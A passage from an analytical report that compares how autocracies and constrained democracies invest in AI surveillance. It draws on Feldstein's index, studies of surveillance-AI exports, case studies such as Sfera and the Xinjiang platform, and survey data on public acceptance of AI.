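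The index records only whether a country has any AI surveillance. Feldstein thought the available information was too limited to grade countries by how much they used without introducing his own bias. In 2017 the Chinese company Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a free surveillance system to show off its products. The index counts a gift like that as use, just as it counts a system that watches an entire province. It also doesn't separate lawful policing from repression, although Feldstein judges that autocratic governments are more likely to abuse the technology.

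Public sources may also make democracies look like heavier users than they are, because democracies have freer newspapers and more open contracts. Feldstein left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because he had only circumstantial or anecdotal evidence about them.

Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* lists 97 of 179 countries as users of AI surveillance. Some of the increase from the previous version may come from a broader definition, since the update adds social media monitoring. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), Feldstein counts 52 of the 97 as democracies. He also identifies 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features. Of these, 44 (66 percent) had AI surveillance, compared with 47 percent of all other countries.

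Feldstein chose the swing states partly by his own judgement, so the comparison is rough. It still fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a technology that adds to a ruler's advantage is worth most to a ruler who is neither very weak nor already safe. Carrozza and colleagues also suggest a practical reason for the pattern. China built its digital surveillance on an existing network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants that reached into daily life. A government without such a network can now buy a packaged system, and may gain more from it than China gains from adding cameras.

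### Who imports surveillance AI

Counting sales comes a little closer to measuring intensity. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from Feldstein's sources and searched for deals by every surveillance AI company they could identify. They found 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

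| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies signed more than twice as many deals as the other group, but they are richer and import more advanced technology in general. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 other groups of technology products, such as robots and drones. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one sold each technology to the other.

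After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy the other technologies in the study from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was only 0.5 points. So when they describe these regimes as more likely to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to the same regimes' imports of other technologies. A passage in the *World Development Report 2026* omits that qualification and describes such regimes simply as "more likely to import surveillance technologies".

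With the same adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no detectable tilt towards either group.

China also has a larger advantage in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies. Beraja and colleagues suggest that state subsidies and police contracts help explain this. Restraint by American companies is a weaker explanation, because Chinese exports already went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies before any of those companies restricted their sales. Three of the 23 American companies in the data have banned some surveillance AI sales, the first in 2018.

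In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests a link between these purchases and fear of losing power. Mature democracies did not react this way, and unrest had no such effect on imports of American AI or of other Chinese technologies.

The evidence that Chinese police also bought more AI after local unrest is stronger. Annual figures can't show whether a government ordered the cameras before or after the protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to help rule out hidden causes in the Chinese study, but they had no equivalent here. A government that was already becoming more repressive could have provoked the protests and bought the cameras as part of the same policy. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that surveillance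 AI is part of a broader set of purchases.

Imports are also an incomplete measure of public investment. China, the United States and Israel make their own surveillance systems, so they can spend heavily without importing any. The data also include sales to private companies, only some of which were working for a government.

### Why another study found no Chinese lean

Ünver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that China and the United States each sold AI to both autocracies and democracies, contrary to the common belief that autocracies buy from China and democracies from the United States. They used three datasets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank. Regime type helped predict who bought American AI, but not who bought Chinese AI. America's customers were a smaller, wealthier group, and the best predictors of American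 sales included military spending and income per person. China's customers were so varied that no robust pattern emerged.

Ünver and Ertan studied AI products in general, while Beraja and colleagues concentrated on facial recognition and related systems, but their counts conflict even on surveillance. Ünver and Ertan found that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. Feldstein's 2019 index, however, listed Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, and Beraja and colleagues found China selling to 83 of the larger economies and the United States to 57. Differences in statistical technique can't explain opposite results from a simple count of countries, so the datasets must define surveillance, or a sale, differently.

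The comparison with other technologies explains less of the disagreement. China sells other frontier products about equally to both kinds of regime, so leaving out that comparison would barely change the estimate of how much its AI sales lean toward one kind.

Income could matter more than regime type. The main estimates by Beraja and colleagues adjust for the size of an importer's economy but not for its income per person. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, and a poor country may choose Chinese systems because they are cheap. Feldstein reports that Chinese companies' offers often come with soft loans, which particularly help buyers such as Kenya, Laos and Uzbekistan.

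Beraja and colleagues examined 167 other characteristics of importing countries and found that few predicted Chinese sales as well as regime type. But they tested these one at a time, which can't separate the effects of autocracy and poverty where the two occur together. They did test Chinese aid alongside regime type, and including it made no difference.

They also group weak democracies with autocracies. If weak democracies do much of the buying, this grouping will show a Chinese lean that comparing all democracies with all autocracies would miss. Feldstein's swing states suggest this could be happening.

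The two teams' findings are closer on what happens to the buyers. Ünver and Ertan (2023) found that the drift towards autocracy that people attribute to Chinese AI also appears among countries that import American AI. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from China during unrest. Their estimate for purchases from the United States was similar but less certain. In both cases, a government's desire for more control may have caused both the purchase and the decline.

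An autocracy that wants surveillance technology can usually find a supplier. When Feldstein wrote in 2022, Huawei was building "safe cities" in Saudi Arabia, the Japanese company NEC was providing facial recognition cameras, and the British arms manufacturer BAE was supplying equipment to intercept internet traffic. If one country restricts its exports, a buyer with that many options may switch suppliers without cutting its budget.

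### What governments fund

Even if autocracies and constrained states spent the same amount, they might spend it on different things. American federal awards up to 2024 went mainly to civilian science, while the best Chinese records concern police contracts, but these records come from different kinds of source and can't be compared directly. To compare regimes properly, researchers would have to sort many governments' spending into domestic control, defence, research and public services, but Stanford HAI notes that comprehensive cross-country data on AI procurement remain limited.

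A programme's official purpose can also be misleading. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems in six countries from original idea to present use.

| System | Place | Official purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates for local policing | Federal agencies gained access through informal data sharing |
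| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Thirteen police forces adopted them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | The city ended it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Security | Officials used it to single out Uyghurs for detention |
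| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by facial recognition | Police used it to detain protesters |

Spending on public services in an autocracy can also pay for domestic control. A budget analyst would probably have classified Sfera as public transport, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested some former protesters ahead of public holidays, before any new protest had begun.

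Businesses and homeowners' associations buy many of the American cameras, so much of the cost never appears in a public budget. But if the police can obtain the data whenever they ask, the cameras still add to public AI capability. A constrained state may therefore have more surveillance than its budget shows, particularly if private owners face weaker rules than the police do.

Sania and colleagues expected the six systems to differ by regime, but found no clear difference. Governments introduced most of them on public safety grounds, and several followed a security crisis. In both democracies and autocracies, governments linked databases originally compiled for other purposes, and safeguards failed because users ignored them.

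These similarities don't mean that the systems did similar harm. Sania and colleagues looked for features that make repression easier and left for later work those that restrain it. They also needed detailed information in English, which ruled out the most secret systems. Amsterdam's welfare software and the Xinjiang platform both treated minorities differently from other people, but the Amsterdam software wrongly flagged applications during testing, while the Xinjiang platform helped to put people in camps.

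The Amsterdam case suggests that one way constraints affect investment is by making projects more likely to be cancelled. The city published test results showing that its software was more likely to make mistakes about people who weren't Dutch, and then dropped the software. Of the six systems, it is the only one that officials formally dismantled. A government that expects to cancel one project in five must pay 25 percent more for each one that survives, which gives it a reason to buy less, although the projects it cancels may be the ones least worth having.

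### China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates

Comparing three countries with large AI ambitions helps separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth, size and foreign threat. China and the United Arab Emirates are both autocracies, but the Emirates are small and rich. The United States is large, rich and constrained.

| | China | United States | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
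| Main rivalry over AI | United States | China | Saudi Arabia, for regional leadership |
| Public computing | Planned national network of data centres | Pentagon request for its own data centres | Partnerships with American companies |
| Other programmes | State investment funds and police purchases | Genesis Mission, for scientific research | Falcon language models |
| Who could block the money | No independent body | Congress and the courts | No independent body |

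China and the United States have very different political systems, but both are enormous and each regards the other as its main rival. Both want large-scale computing that the government controls. The clearest difference is that Chinese leaders can promise money years ahead, while the Pentagon depends on Congress for its budget.

The American programme includes civilian research as well as military work. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission's ambitions have drawn comparison with the Manhattan Project. A constrained state can therefore present civilian research as part of a national contest, which makes it even harder to separate spending on rivalry from spending on science.

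The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy, but in computing it looks more like a small democracy than like China, which suggests that regime type is not the main influence on how it invests in AI. Stanford HAI lists it among the countries with a partnership under OpenAI's Stargate project, along with Britain, Norway, South Korea, India and Argentina. Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, also has counterparts in democracies, including Chile's Latam-GPT. A country with few engineers and a small home market has good reasons to work with foreign companies, whether or not it is a democracy.

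Wealth gives the Emirates options that most autocracies lack. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is a partner in the American part of Stargate, so the Emirates can gain influence over infrastructure they don't host. Autocracy alone doesn't explain this, since Norway, a democracy with oil money, also owns shares in foreign technology companies through its sovereign wealth fund.

Autocracies don't clearly lead in state-backed supercomputers. In 2025 China had as many as North America, Europe and Central Asia combined, but the Middle East and North Africa had only three. These figures exclude planned systems, so they probably understate the Gulf's ambitions.

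Constrained states can also spend heavily when they feel threatened. According to Chatham House, the European Union spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, with a growing share going to new technologies, including AI. Yet investment in defence technology is about three times as high in the United States as in all European NATO members combined, although almost all these countries are democracies. Stanford HAI finds that Israel specialises in AI for security and defence and Estonia in AI for education. Both countries hold competitive elections, so regime type can't explain this difference, though Israel's frequent wars might.

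In an analysis of defence investment, Chatham House (2026) argues that geopolitical tension and worry about depending on foreign technology are pushing more countries to develop their own AI. It expects high defence spending to give smaller powers a chance to catch up. If so, whether a country is threatened may come to matter more than whether it is an autocracy or a democracy.

The three countries differ in too many ways to settle the question. A stronger test would compare the share of national income spent on AI by neighbours that face the same threat and have similar incomes but different political systems. It would also have to count police, military and research spending separately, because an autocracy could spend more than its neighbour on one and less on the others.

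### Public acceptance and the political cost of investing

Autocracies may also find AI easier to fund because fewer people object to it. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. People in more democratic countries were less willing to accept AI, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less.

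Some of this reflects other differences between countries. Each extra point on the democracy index went with a fall of 0.133 points in acceptance before adjustment, and 0.046 after Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for income, age, education and knowledge of AI. After adjustment, a difference of five points on the index, roughly that between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, corresponds to 0.2 or 0.3 points on the survey's seven-point scales. The results for acceptance and trustworthiness remained statistically significant, but the result for trust did not.

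The relationship held without China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, which combine low democracy scores with unusually positive views of AI. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, which makes it less likely that AI had already changed the political systems.

Kiss and Rosa-García offer several possible explanations, including that people used to unexplained official decisions may be less troubled by unexplained decisions from a machine. Fear could also affect the answers, since people who are afraid to share their opinions with the police may not share them with a pollster either. A sample of 47 countries is also too small to rule out every other difference between them as an explanation.

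The survey asked about AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence on whether voters would punish a government for buying it. People may feel differently about chatbots than about AI in missile defences or facial recognition in the street. Suppose that, because of public distrust, an elected government loses support with each unit it buys, and values that support at a tenth of the unit's price. Its best response to a rival with 25 units would fall from 25 to 22.7. A loss of that size would be noticeable, but a moderate increase in the foreign threat or in the usefulness of AI could easily outweigh it.

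Autocracies still face some political backlash. Carrozza and colleagues argue that when Chinese citizens notice surveillance and censorship, they may lose confidence in the institutions responsible, and they cite research that links low trust with more protest. An autocracy that silences critics may learn of objections only after it has paid for a system, whereas an elected government often hears them while it is still deciding whether to buy.
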